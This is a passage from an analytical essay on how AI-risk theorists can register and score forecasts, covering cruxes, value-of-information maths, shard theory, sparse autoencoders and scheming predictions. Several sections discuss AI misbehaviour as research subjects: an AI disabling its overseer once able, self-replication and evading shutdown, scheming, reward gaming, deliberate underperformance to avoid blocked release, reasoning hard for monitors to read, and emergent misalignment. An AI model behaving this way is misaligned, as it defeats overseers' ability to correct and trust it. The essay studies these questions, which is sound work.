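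Entrants therefore knew how large a change the fund would reward, and they could calculate a limit on how often to expect one. By Carlsmith's rule, a fund whose probability was 15% should have given itself at most a 15/35, or 43%, chance of ever reaching 35%, and at most a 20% chance of reaching 75%. Entrants didn't know what kind of argument or finding would cause such a change. The people whose minds had to change would also decide whether they had changed, although the fund arranged for superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) to judge entries too.

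FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, six weeks before the deadline. The fund's staff resigned and the prizes lapsed. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, another large funder of AI safety work, ran a smaller contest on two of the same questions and gave $225,000 to six essays. Its judges set no thresholds and rewarded essays for informing their thinking, so nobody has learned whether publishing thresholds leads to better arguments.

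### Searching for a crux together

Double crux is a method for finding a crux that two people in a dispute share, since one person's crux may not matter to the other. Duncan Sabien described it in 2016, when he worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, a California nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. His example was a dispute over school uniforms. One person favours uniforms because they think uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. The other thinks uniforms don't have this effect, but would support them if they did. Instead of arguing about uniforms, the two can find out whether they have this effect in schools that adopt them.

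The two people look for a statement they disagree about, where each is willing to change sides on the main question if they turn out to be wrong about the statement. To find one, each person lists what their view depends on, and the two compare lists. If they find a shared item but still can't settle it, they treat it as the new dispute and start again.

Sabien's conditions are hard to meet because few people hold a view about advanced AI for a single reason. Someone who worries about unintended goals, careless companies and war between great powers may not change sides if only one of these worries turns out to be unfounded. Two people who disagree can still use a weaker form of the method, looking for questions whose answers would move each of them part of the way.

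In December 2022 Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture searched for cruxes in a written conversation. Alfour was pessimistic mainly because researchers get so little feedback on whether their alignment methods will work. He expected methods that succeed in the laboratory to break once AI systems are out in the world. For example, a system might store information on the internet, where researchers who had learned to read the activity inside the model would miss it. Christiano thought that researchers could study the main dangers in advance. He gave them a more than 50% chance of doing this for deceptive AI, if deception turns out to be a problem at all.

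The disagreement narrowed as they went on. Christiano accepted that a model with only a pencil and paper could in principle reason its way to overthrowing humanity without any sign of the plan inside the model. Alfour's remaining worry was that developers might align each model and still lose control of the larger system that the models and their tools would form. Christiano replied that people who judge an AI's plans can also judge whether those plans will create such a system, and asked at which point this would fail.

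They also disagreed on two questions about the near future. Christiano predicted that AI companies would put between 5% and 50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how serious the risks looked, while Alfour expected 1% to 5%. Christiano also described a laboratory result that he thought would persuade the leading companies to slow down. In it, an AI is corrected whenever it tries to cheat, and it learns to behave. A more capable version also behaves well until it can disable its overseer, then does so without any earlier failed attempts. Alfour doubted that laboratory results would persuade the companies.

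The conversation helped Christiano and Alfour understand each other's views better, and it shows readers where they disagree, but nobody can now score it. Neither man said how far any of these answers would change his view of the overall danger, and they wrote no rules for what counts as investment in alignment. If companies turn out to spend 5% on alignment, each man can say he was right. Christiano expected this problem, saying that Alfour would look at the spending and decide that most of it wasn't real alignment work. Christiano was more exact in a bet with Yudkowsky about a mathematics competition, where he said how far losing would change his view.

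### Putting a value on a crux

Rosenberg and Karger tried to do this with numbers. They and their colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, recruited people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find the best cruxes they could. To rank the cruxes, they needed to measure how good each one was.

An event that would change your mind completely is of little use as a crux if it will almost certainly never happen. The value of information (VOI) of a question therefore weights each possible change of mind by its probability:

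VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(¬C) × KL(P(U|¬C), P(U))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

with logarithms to base 10. It is the amount by which you would expect to improve your score if you replaced an old forecast q with a better-informed forecast p, when the score is the logarithm of the probability you gave to what actually happened. Rosenberg and colleagues chose it because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a change from 15% to 18%.

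Their best-known crux asks whether, by the end of 2030, expert evaluators will conclude that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down. Two participants, under the aliases Yael and Blake, gave these answers:

| | Now | If evaluators find these abilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yael's credence in catastrophe | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
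| Blake's credence in catastrophe | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Disagreement, measured with KL | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 |

Yael thought the event 31.5% likely. For her, KL(0.305, 0.229) is about 0.0066 and KL(0.194, 0.229) is about 0.0016, so

VOI = 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.0032

That means little by itself, so Rosenberg and colleagues compare it with the most Yael could learn from any question. If she learned for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, the VOI would be about 0.234. The replication crux has 1.35% of that VOI. For Blake its VOI is less than one millionth, because he would barely change his forecast whatever the answer.

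The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer would narrow the gap between two people. Let D be their disagreement, found by adding KL in both directions, KL(a, b) + KL(b, a), where a and b are their credences. Then

VOD = D now − [p × D if C happens + (1 − p) × D if it doesn't]

The two people will usually disagree about the chance of C, so p has to be a compromise. Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of the odds. Blake's 15% is odds of 0.176 and Yael's 31.5% is odds of 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which is a probability of about 22.2%. So

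VOD ≈ 0.493 − (0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401) ≈ 0.026

or 5.35% of their present disagreement. A question with a negative VOD would be expected to drive people further apart.

Rosenberg and colleagues translate the 5.35% into about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between Yael and Blake. Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives about 1.0. Both are small fractions of the gap, and Yael and Blake were the median pair on the study's best crux.

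The coherence condition helps explain why. Yael's credences must average out to 22.9%, and Blake hardly moves, so she still expects a gap of 22.7 points after 2030. Blake thinks the event is less likely than Yael does, so he expects her to end up less worried, with a gap of about 20.9 points. All of the expected convergence comes from their disagreement about the chance of the event. In general, two people who agree on how likely an event is can't expect its outcome to bring them closer, on either measure, so Sabien was right to require that the two parties disagree about the crux itself.

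Two people have the best possible crux when they disagree about whether an event will happen but agree about what it would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine one person who gives extinction from AI a 1% chance and another who gives it 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely otherwise, but the first gives that growth a 1% chance and the second 44%. When 2030 comes, almost all of their disagreement will disappear. The Forecasting Research Institute suspects that people who disagree a lot rarely have a crux like this, because if they did, they would already disagree less. That doesn't quite follow, since the imaginary pair can keep disagreeing until 2030, but the study found no crux close to this good.

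### What two months of argument changed

The study ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people. Eleven were sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. They came from a 2022 tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in that tournament had hardly moved either side. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists concerned about the risk, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

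Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, argued on a private forum, and met members of the other camp in about 35 moderated video calls, in which each had to summarize the other's view. The organizers collected about 250 ideas for cruxes. They turned 33 of them into questions that participants spent up to ten minutes each on, and four into questions that participants spent about an hour each on.

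The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the organizers defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of those cited how policymakers and the public had begun to respond to AI risk that spring, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

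Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because in a survey afterwards each camp could state the other's main arguments well. The camps did look to very different evidence, as some of their most informative questions show:

| Camp | Event by 2030 | Chance | Credence in catastrophe if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | Three of five named alignment researchers say their own estimate of the risk has halved | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |
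| Concerned | Two great powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% |
| Concerned | Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gather resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
| Sceptics | The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Sceptics | Top superforecasters think it over 90% likely that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
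| Sceptics | Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% |

(Every figure is a median taken across the camp separately, so the numbers in a row needn't satisfy the coherence condition, as one person's must.)

For each camp, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. That is a reasonable answer, since people whose judgement you trust will probably have had a good reason, but it is a poor crux for a theorist to publish because it doesn't specify the reason. It also doesn't help settle the dispute. The median sceptic wouldn't move at all if the alignment researchers became less worried, so the question about those researchers had the most negative VOD of all and would be expected to widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%.

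The replication question did best at bringing the two camps' forecasts together, and was the most useful crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned camp lowering its forecasts slightly if 2030 arrives without evaluators finding these abilities. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators did find them, but this contributes less because that sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance.

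Six questions had no informational value for the median member of either camp, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release. Another question showed why a crux has to include a direction. Whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was more informative to the concerned camp than any question about 2030. Across both camps, ten people said such growth would make them more worried, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it. Economists and AI researchers have argued at length about whether such growth will happen, but they haven't settled what it would imply.

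The search for cruxes also found agreement that was not apparent from the headline numbers. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outdo humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned camp 40%, to some terrible outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. They disagreed mostly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Events before 2030 are unlikely to provide much evidence about which forecast is closer.

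Rosenberg and colleagues think the disagreement about AI reflected more fundamental differences in outlook. The concerned camp was more willing to trust arguments with several steps, while the sceptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that people who predict a break with history have to offer a longer argument than those who don't. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one which fails to persuade skilled forecasters is probably not good enough. The sceptics' record was mostly on questions about the next year or two, as Rosenberg and colleagues admit, so I consider it weak evidence about the year 2100.

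Scientists often change their minds only slightly, even when they run experiments with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), about 34% of the researchers who had taken part in such projects reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One participant objected to the question: "Scientists' priors are not relevant for science!"

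### Do people move as they said they would?

All of these calculations assume that people can predict their own reactions, and the study gives some reason to doubt that they can. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but during the same two months, several of them lowered their forecasts because policymakers were paying attention.

Their answers also depended on how long they thought. One question asked about two disasters caused by AI before 2030, the second much worse than the first. After ten minutes of thought, the median concerned participant said these disasters would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. After an hour, the median was 17%, lower than their starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. With only eleven people in each camp, the ranking of most questions is also partly luck.

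Part of the trouble is that "if C happens" has two meanings. A forecaster may imagine adding C to the world and changing nothing else, or may ask what else must be true in a world where C has happened. For example, a strict new law on AI might reduce the danger and also be a sign that something has gone badly wrong. Most participants seem to have taken the question in the second sense, which is the right one for the coherence condition. But this means readers can't infer from a crux whether its author thinks the event itself would be good or bad.

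CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, raises a more basic objection to the numbers. It argues that most uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance, for which a single probability isn't always the best tool. Suppose you know that one side of a die has a star, and that three other sides might have one. The probability of rolling a star is then somewhere between 1/6 and 4/6. On this view, someone could learn a great deal about AI by narrowing such a range without changing their best guess, and VOI wouldn't measure what they had learned. I think this is a fair criticism of VOI, but an author who prefers ranges can still write a crux by saying how each end of the range would move.

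People who state a crux are not obliged to change their minds if it resolves against them. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought negotiate "Bayesian reputational bets". Each side would agree beforehand how much a given result should change its beliefs, and scorecards would then record whether each side updated as agreed.

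Such a scorecard needs a clear result, and the replication crux may not provide one. Its rules refer to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or "a project with similar goals". Evaluators may set their own standard for how well a model must perform. If their conclusions differ, a panel of experts decides what most of the relevant projects believe. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that one criterion looked much harder than the rest, because leading models run on specialized hardware that would take a team of human engineers to set up.

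Later results have made the ambiguity more serious. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two freely downloadable models, given ordinary software tools, had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. In August 2025, METR examined GPT-5, a much stronger model, and judged it unlikely to cause a catastrophe by replicating outside its developers' control. Models have improved a lot since then, so METR's judgement may not hold for the newest ones. But the two teams were also using different standards. Copying files to another part of a computer is much easier for a model than paying for servers and evading people who want to switch it off. Yael would move to 30.5% on one reading of the rules and 19.4% on the other.

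## Registering forecasts alongside theoretical work

Theorists who register a forecast can avoid most of the ambiguity in the replication crux by writing exact resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the event happened, before anyone has a result to defend.

In the programming task, a model could finish sooner by using another person's computing power. The claim "capable models will grab resources" is too vague to score. A usable forecast names the model, the number of runs, how often the model must take the computing power, and a deadline (for example, at least 5 of 100 runs by 30 June 2027). It also lists foreseeable problems that would void the forecast, such as the model being too weak to detect the opportunity.

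Authors should also publish their credence in the theory separately from their credence in the experiment, because different combinations of the two can produce the same forecast. Suppose two theorists each give a 56% chance that an unintended goal will appear in a test, and both think it 20% likely to appear if the theory is false. One is 90% sure of the theory but doubts the experiment, and gives the goal only a 60% chance of appearing if the theory is true. The other is only 50% sure of the theory but trusts the experiment, and gives the goal a 92% chance of appearing if the theory is true.

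0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56

0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.56

If the goal doesn't appear, the first theorist's confidence should drop from 90% to about 82%, and the second's from 50% to about 9%. Both forecast 56%, so readers who saw only that number couldn't have known how much the result should change either theorist's confidence.

The remaining steps are clerical, but people often skip them. The author dates the forecast, posts it publicly, and leaves the old number in place when revising it. Someone other than the author, named in advance, judges how the forecast resolved. The author then publishes the score and lists any forecasts that couldn't be resolved. Psychologists who preregister a study also fix their hypotheses and analysis beforehand, though they don't usually attach probabilities.

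### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − y)²

A theorist who gives an unintended goal a 60% chance of appearing scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if it appears and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of the individual scores.

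The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

The same theorist's log score is −ln 0.6 = 0.51 if the goal appears and −ln 0.4 = 0.92 if it doesn't. Lower is again better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.69 either way. The difference between two people's log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their forecasts. If one theorist said 90%, another said 50%, and the event happened, their scores differ by ln 1.8 = 0.59.

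Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely expects a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 for saying 60%, but 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33 for saying 90%. The rules differ most near certainty. A failed forecast of 99.99% has a Brier score of almost 1, barely worse than a failed 99%. Its log score is 9.2, twice the 4.6 for a failed 99%, and a failed 100% has an infinite log score.

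A forecasting score is hard to interpret without a suitable baseline. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents more than 5,000 questions about whether further training on a given dataset would make a given model more prone to a given fault, such as deception or flattery. The paper's best forecasting system had an average Brier score of 0.134, where lower is better. The answer was yes for only about 22% of the test questions, so forecasting 22% every time would have scored about 0.17. That is a harder baseline to beat than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

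### Shard theory and the maze

Alex Turner and others developed shard theory, an account of how training shapes an AI's values. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives rewards for its actions, and training strengthens the computations that led to those rewards. According to shard theory, the agent develops several separate urges, called shards, and doesn't usually come to want the reward itself. Each shard becomes active in situations like those where it led to rewards before. If the theory is right, researchers should be able to predict from an agent's history of rewards which goals it will form and when each will control its behavior. They should also find that goals consist of smaller parts that they can manipulate separately.

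In early 2023 Turner's team studied a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse through mazes, with the cheese always somewhere in the 5×5 squares at the top right. Turner's team put the cheese elsewhere and observed what happened at forks where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. Team members recorded their own predictions as they went. Before releasing any results, Turner, posting as TurnTrout, published a list of questions in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023) so that outsiders could answer them too. He promised to share the results whatever they were. Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues then reported their findings in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023).

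| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The mouse prefers cheese that is close in a straight line, even after allowing for how far it has to walk (the team, using shard theory) | Correct in the main analysis, less reliable in a second set of 10,000 runs |
| The mouse is more likely to choose the cheese at forks nearer the top-right corner (the team) | Wrong. The analysis showed the opposite, and the team came to think this was a statistical artefact |
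| The network plans towards a single goal (outsiders' answers ranged from 0.5% to 80%) | The team concluded that it has several goals |
| Adding or subtracting patterns of activity can quickly change a language model's values without retraining (Turner, 60%) | Turner later claimed a success |

The first of these supports shard theory most if rival theories implied something else. The team compared shard theory with "classic" reasoning about reinforcement learning, on which the mouse should care only about the number of steps to the cheese. But one outsider also predicted that straight-line distance would matter, based on the design of the network, which processes its picture of the maze in small patches. (The outsider had talked to the team and warned that this might have given too much away.) On that account, the effect comes from the network's design and would appear whether or not shard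 theory is right about goals. Turner also argued that people often treat reward as what training selects for first, with everything else only breaking ties, though a reader asked whether anyone believes this.

It was unclear how some of the questions would be judged. Two began "We will conclude that", which left the team to decide the answer, and one respondent declined to give a percentage and wrote "conclude what you want". Another respondent was 75% confident that the team wouldn't be able to steer the mouse to the top-left or bottom-right of very large mazes at least a third of the time by editing less than a tenth of the network's activity. When this person asked for the result, Turner, who hadn't run the numbers, guessed that his team could do it about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. By that guess, the forecast was wrong if reaching either corner often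 enough counted as success, and right if the team had to manage both.

The dates matter for Turner's 60% forecast because he revised it twice. He recorded it in January 2023, after seeing the technique work on a few mazes. He lowered it to 35% on 4 March because some similar edits had failed, then raised it to 65% on 9 March. In 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used a related method to make one of them bring up the Golden Gate Bridge obsessively, and Turner claimed credit for his foresight. If he was right, his January forecast has a Brier score of 0.16 and his 4 March forecast 0.42. Because he left all three numbers in place, readers can see both his early insight and his temporary doubt. He admits that he forgot to record a forecast before his most striking experiment, in which he moved the network's internal marker for the cheese and the mouse followed it.

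One reader of the original questions wanted the team to write predictions in pairs, one for what they would expect if an assumption held and one for if it failed. Otherwise, the reader said, anyone who gets a prediction wrong has many ways to explain the error without giving up their favourite assumptions. This is the Duhem–Quine problem again, and paired predictions are a good answer to it.

A critic thought the network was too weak to provide much evidence about smarter agents. The critic predicted that by the time agents reach human ability, modelling them as planning towards one goal will be simpler and more accurate than modelling them as collections of shards. Turner disagreed and offered to bet. The critic then suggested training DreamerV3, a more advanced learning method, on the same mazes. Turner's network got the cheese in 69% of the test mazes that had a fork. The critic would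 have bet at even odds that a DreamerV3 agent would succeed in more than 90%, and gave a 20% chance that it would succeed in more than 99%. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by a success rate above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%.

So they had found a test on which they disagreed. But Turner said the result would do little to support or undermine shard theory as applied to language models. A DreamerV3 result could therefore have worsened his forecasting record without changing his view of the systems that matter most.

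### Ten forecasts about one paper

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for interpreting a neural network. It re-expresses the network's internal activity as a large number of "features", only a few of which are active at once, and researchers hope that each feature represents one recognizable idea. Stephen Casper wanted interpretability researchers to show that their tools beat simpler methods on practical tasks. On 5 May 2024, he published ten forecasts about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. The paper came out later that month, and Casper (2024) graded his own forecasts in *EIS XIII*.

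| What the paper would contain | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging by eye whether features make sense | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Changing behaviour by turning hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning through the features that beats standard methods | 20% | No | 0.04 |
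| Using the autoencoder to block abilities outside its training data | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that wasn't in that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Detecting anomalies, such as jailbreaks | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| Making the model robust by training it against disturbances to its features | 10% | No | 0.01 |
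| Making arbitrary edits to the model, not hand-picked ones | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

His average Brier score is 0.022 and his average log score is 0.14, both excellent. The first three items were fairly easy, since researchers had already done all of them in earlier work. He judged that Anthropic's experiments with safety-relevant features counted towards the third item and not the sixth, because Anthropic hadn't shown that its method could compete with others. Counting the sixth item as achieved would have worsened his average Brier score to 0.072.

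Casper then used the forecasts to grade Anthropic. He gave the paper 1 − p points for each item it contained and subtracted p points for each item it lacked, for a total of −0.74. This equals the number of items in the paper, 3, minus the number he had expected, 3.74. He said the paper had underperformed his expectations, and that he was beginning to suspect that Anthropic's interpretability research had more to do with "safety washing", or looking good on safety, than with practical safety work.

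The misses give this suspicion little support. If the seven unlikely items were independent, Casper's own numbers implied a good chance that none of them would happen:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.33

By Carlsmith's rule, an observation you thought 33% likely can at most triple your credence in any explanation of it. Someone who gave safety washing a 10% chance before the paper should have raised that to at most 30%, even if safety washing made all seven misses certain. The limit is probably lower, because a paper that compared sparse autoencoders with other methods on one task would be more likely to do so on several, which makes seven misses together less surprising.

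Casper had other reasons too. He thought the paper made sweeping claims and left out earlier work on how interpretability methods can mislead, and that Anthropic's publicity had real consequences. The venture capital firm a16z had told governments that researchers had solved the problem of understanding how AI models work. Readers replied that a16z was to blame, since Anthropic's researchers had openly said how much remained to be done. Casper called these points basically fair. Another reader defended the paper for showing that the method works on a large model, an experiment that independent researchers can't afford to run. Others shared Casper's worry that people overrate this kind of work. One compared the paper to a profitable company whose shares fall because investors had expected more.

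Forecasts about "the next paper" also mix up what a method can do with what a company decides to publish together. When Casper made a second set of such forecasts, a Google DeepMind researcher told him that a team with one good result would probably write a paper about that result alone, and advised him to use dates instead.

A follow-up Manifold market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, did set a deadline. People bet play money on whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, with a model roughly as good as Anthropic's. The market's creator invited objections for a few days, then resolved it "no" on 2 June. This is better evidence about sparse autoencoders than the contents of one paper, because any laboratory could have made the answer "yes". But three of the ten had already happened, so "no" means only that researchers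 achieved at most four of the other seven.

### Six predictions about scheming

An AI is scheming if it performs well in training in order to gain power or protect its goals later. When Carlsmith wrote a report on this possibility in 2023, he had to argue mostly about systems that didn't exist yet. By 2025 developers had built reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, can plan, and know a lot about how AI is trained. In *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025), Fabien Roger pointed out that these models' written reasoning showed no signs of scheming in ordinary training, even in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers had put no pressure on its reasoning to look harmless. He lowered his credence from about 25% to about 15% that the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold will be schemers.

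His odds went from 1:3 (25%) to 3:17 (15%), a likelihood ratio of about 0.53, so he treated what he had seen as roughly half as likely if those AIs will scheme as if they won't. But the 25% is what he "might have guessed in 2022". He reconstructed it three years later, and registering forecasts is meant to avoid such reconstructions.

Roger's explanation was that models learn most of what they know from human writing, so their reasoning stays close to human reasoning, which is mostly benign. He added that the same network produces both the short answers and the long reasoning, so a pleasant character in one should carry over to the other. He also argued that training with rewards mainly teaches a model problem-solving tricks and puts little pressure on it to scheme. He attached six numbered predictions to these arguments.

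| | Prediction | Probability | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If a model starts out scheming in its reasoning, about as much training as DeepSeek-R1-Zero had won't remove this, even with a mild penalty for length | 75% | Whether scheming dies out because it wastes time |
| 2 | If a model starts out always trying to game its training, further training improves its guesses about the rewards but doesn't make its reasoning look much more evil | 75% | Whether models avoid gaming only because they aren't able enough |
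| 3 | Researchers can rewrite the reasoning in clear language about every 1,000 steps without much loss of performance | 80% for current models, 50% for the first AI that speeds up safety research tenfold | Whether the reasoning is really human-like |
| 4 | Teaching a model to scheme when it reasons at length takes at least 1.5 times as many examples if it must also learn to be nice when it answers directly | 80% | Whether character carries over between the two modes |
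| 5 | Telling a model to think about what process produced its training data won't help it learn from fewer examples | 90% | Whether awareness of training pays off |
| 6 | Three older models can follow the topics in over 99% of the reasoning of ordinary models trained in 2025 and 2026 | 70% | Whether reasoning stays legible |

Roger said that his probabilities were for the experiments as he described them, and that he was often more confident in the underlying claims, because an experiment can fail for irrelevant reasons. He was right to distinguish the two, but he gave no probabilities for the claims, so readers can't work out how much a failed experiment should lower his confidence in them. The wording of prediction 4 is also muddled. Taken literally, it compares the harder task with training a model with its reasoning switched off, which doesn't fit his argument.

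Testing predictions 1, 2, 4 and 5 requires a special training experiment. Prediction 6 can be tested by reading the reasoning of new models, and its period runs to the end of 2026. Most of the evidence readers brought to the discussion was about legibility, which concerns predictions 3 and 6. A researcher who had studied the reasoning of OpenAI's models said it had become harder to read as training went on, and that this was happening in several model families, with Claude the exception. The models used words such as "watchers" and "illusion" in ways that changed with the context, and the research team had spent a lot of time debating what they meant. The researcher was willing to bet that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the three older models, couldn't understand them either.

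Roger said he would take the other side. But prediction 6, as he had written it, requires the older models to follow only the *topics* of the reasoning, and his critic accepted that this might come true. The critic thought it would be little help, because a model that does alignment research will be thinking about alignment research whether or not it is sabotaging the work. A monitor therefore has to understand more than the topic. Roger expected Claude 3.5 Sonnet to catch clear cases of sabotage and to do worse on borderline ones. A forecast about clear cases would have been harder to write, but it would have addressed their disagreement.

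They also disagreed about the observation that had first changed Roger's view. The critic described an OpenAI model that reasoned at great length about what would earn it rewards. Roger replied that this had happened in test environments whose prompts hint at misbehaviour, and he edited his post to say that he meant regular training. The critic asked why that should matter, since the developers would have used some of those environments for training, and how much Roger's view would change if the same thing appeared elsewhere. Roger agreed that models which deliberately underperform after reading that a high score would block their release are among the best evidence for scheming. He called it a small update and gave no figure.

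The critic had a different explanation for the absence of scheming. They argued that current models don't yet have hidden long-term goals because developers rarely train them on long tasks, though many are working to change that. Someone who believes this also expects to see no scheming today, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1, compared with Roger's 0.53. None of the six predictions covers what happens when developers train models on much longer tasks.

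### Asking outsiders before showing them the result

Casper and Roger recorded what one person expected. To find out whether a result would surprise the field, researchers have to ask other people what they expect before showing them the result. Betley, Evans and colleagues did this before they announced that training a model to write insecure code had made it hostile to humans. The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) describes this as a "pre-registered survey of experts" who failed to predict the result. Evans called it a "little survey", which sounds less formal. The experts didn't give probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them. "Highly surprising" might mean 20% or 2%, and a theory that had predicted the result would gain ten times as much over people who said 2% as over people who said 20%.

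Even a rough survey is useful when people argue later about whether a finding was new. Betley and colleagues published the work in *Nature* as *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, and the journal released the referees' reports. One referee found it very surprising that a model could generalize from insecure code to hatred of humans. Another said it wasn't surprising, because researchers had shown in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so narrow training might switch off refusal everywhere. This referee thought the paper's scientific value seemed to depend entirely on the result being surprising.

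The survey counts against the second referee, since the experts answered after the 2024 finding was public and still didn't expect the result. *On Emergent Misalignment* adds that a model that has stopped refusing requests has no obvious reason to start praising Hitler. One person quoted there had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. The prediction was correct but too vague to earn much credit, and this person was also surprised by the result.

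Anyone who repeats such a survey and asks for probabilities will have to define "the result" exactly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein to reproduce emergent misalignment in 12 freely downloadable models. They found it consistently in only two, and mostly in the largest. Other researchers have since made datasets that produce it more reliably. An expert who had given a 30% chance that "training on insecure code makes models broadly misaligned" would therefore score well or badly depending on the model and the data.

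Chen and colleagues fixed both for every question. They counted a fault as having emerged only if it rose by a statistically significant amount and by more than harmless training would raise it in the same model. They also used AI models as the outsiders. On a version of the test where half the answers were yes, leading models that just read some of the training data and gave a probability did no better than chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was correct 48.8% of the time and Anthropic's Fable 5 51.0%. In the best system, which reached 69.7%, one AI model searched the data for harmful patterns and another rated how strongly and broadly they pushed towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined these ratings with how often each fault had appeared in earlier training runs and how prone the model already was to it.

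Experimenters could use a system like this to get a dated outside forecast before they train anything. For now, its forecasts would mainly cover answers to multiple-choice questions, which Chen and colleagues used to measure the faults. When the researchers used the system's ratings to remove suspect examples from a real training set, the resulting models usually answered those questions better than models trained on all the data, but behaved little better in open-ended conversations.

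## What preregistration in psychology teaches

For more than a decade, psychologists have preregistered studies by posting their hypotheses and analysis plans on a public website before seeing the data. Researchers have since compared hundreds of these plans with the resulting papers, so there is much better evidence about how advance commitments work in psychology than in alignment research.

### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

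In 2011 a leading psychology journal published experiments by Daryl Bem that seemed to show that people can sense the future. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, recall that critics blamed the results on questionable research practices, and that other researchers then pointed out that Bem's methods closely resembled those of ordinary psychology. A few years later, a large team repeated 100 published psychology studies. The original studies had reported 97 statistically significant results, but the repeats produced only 36.

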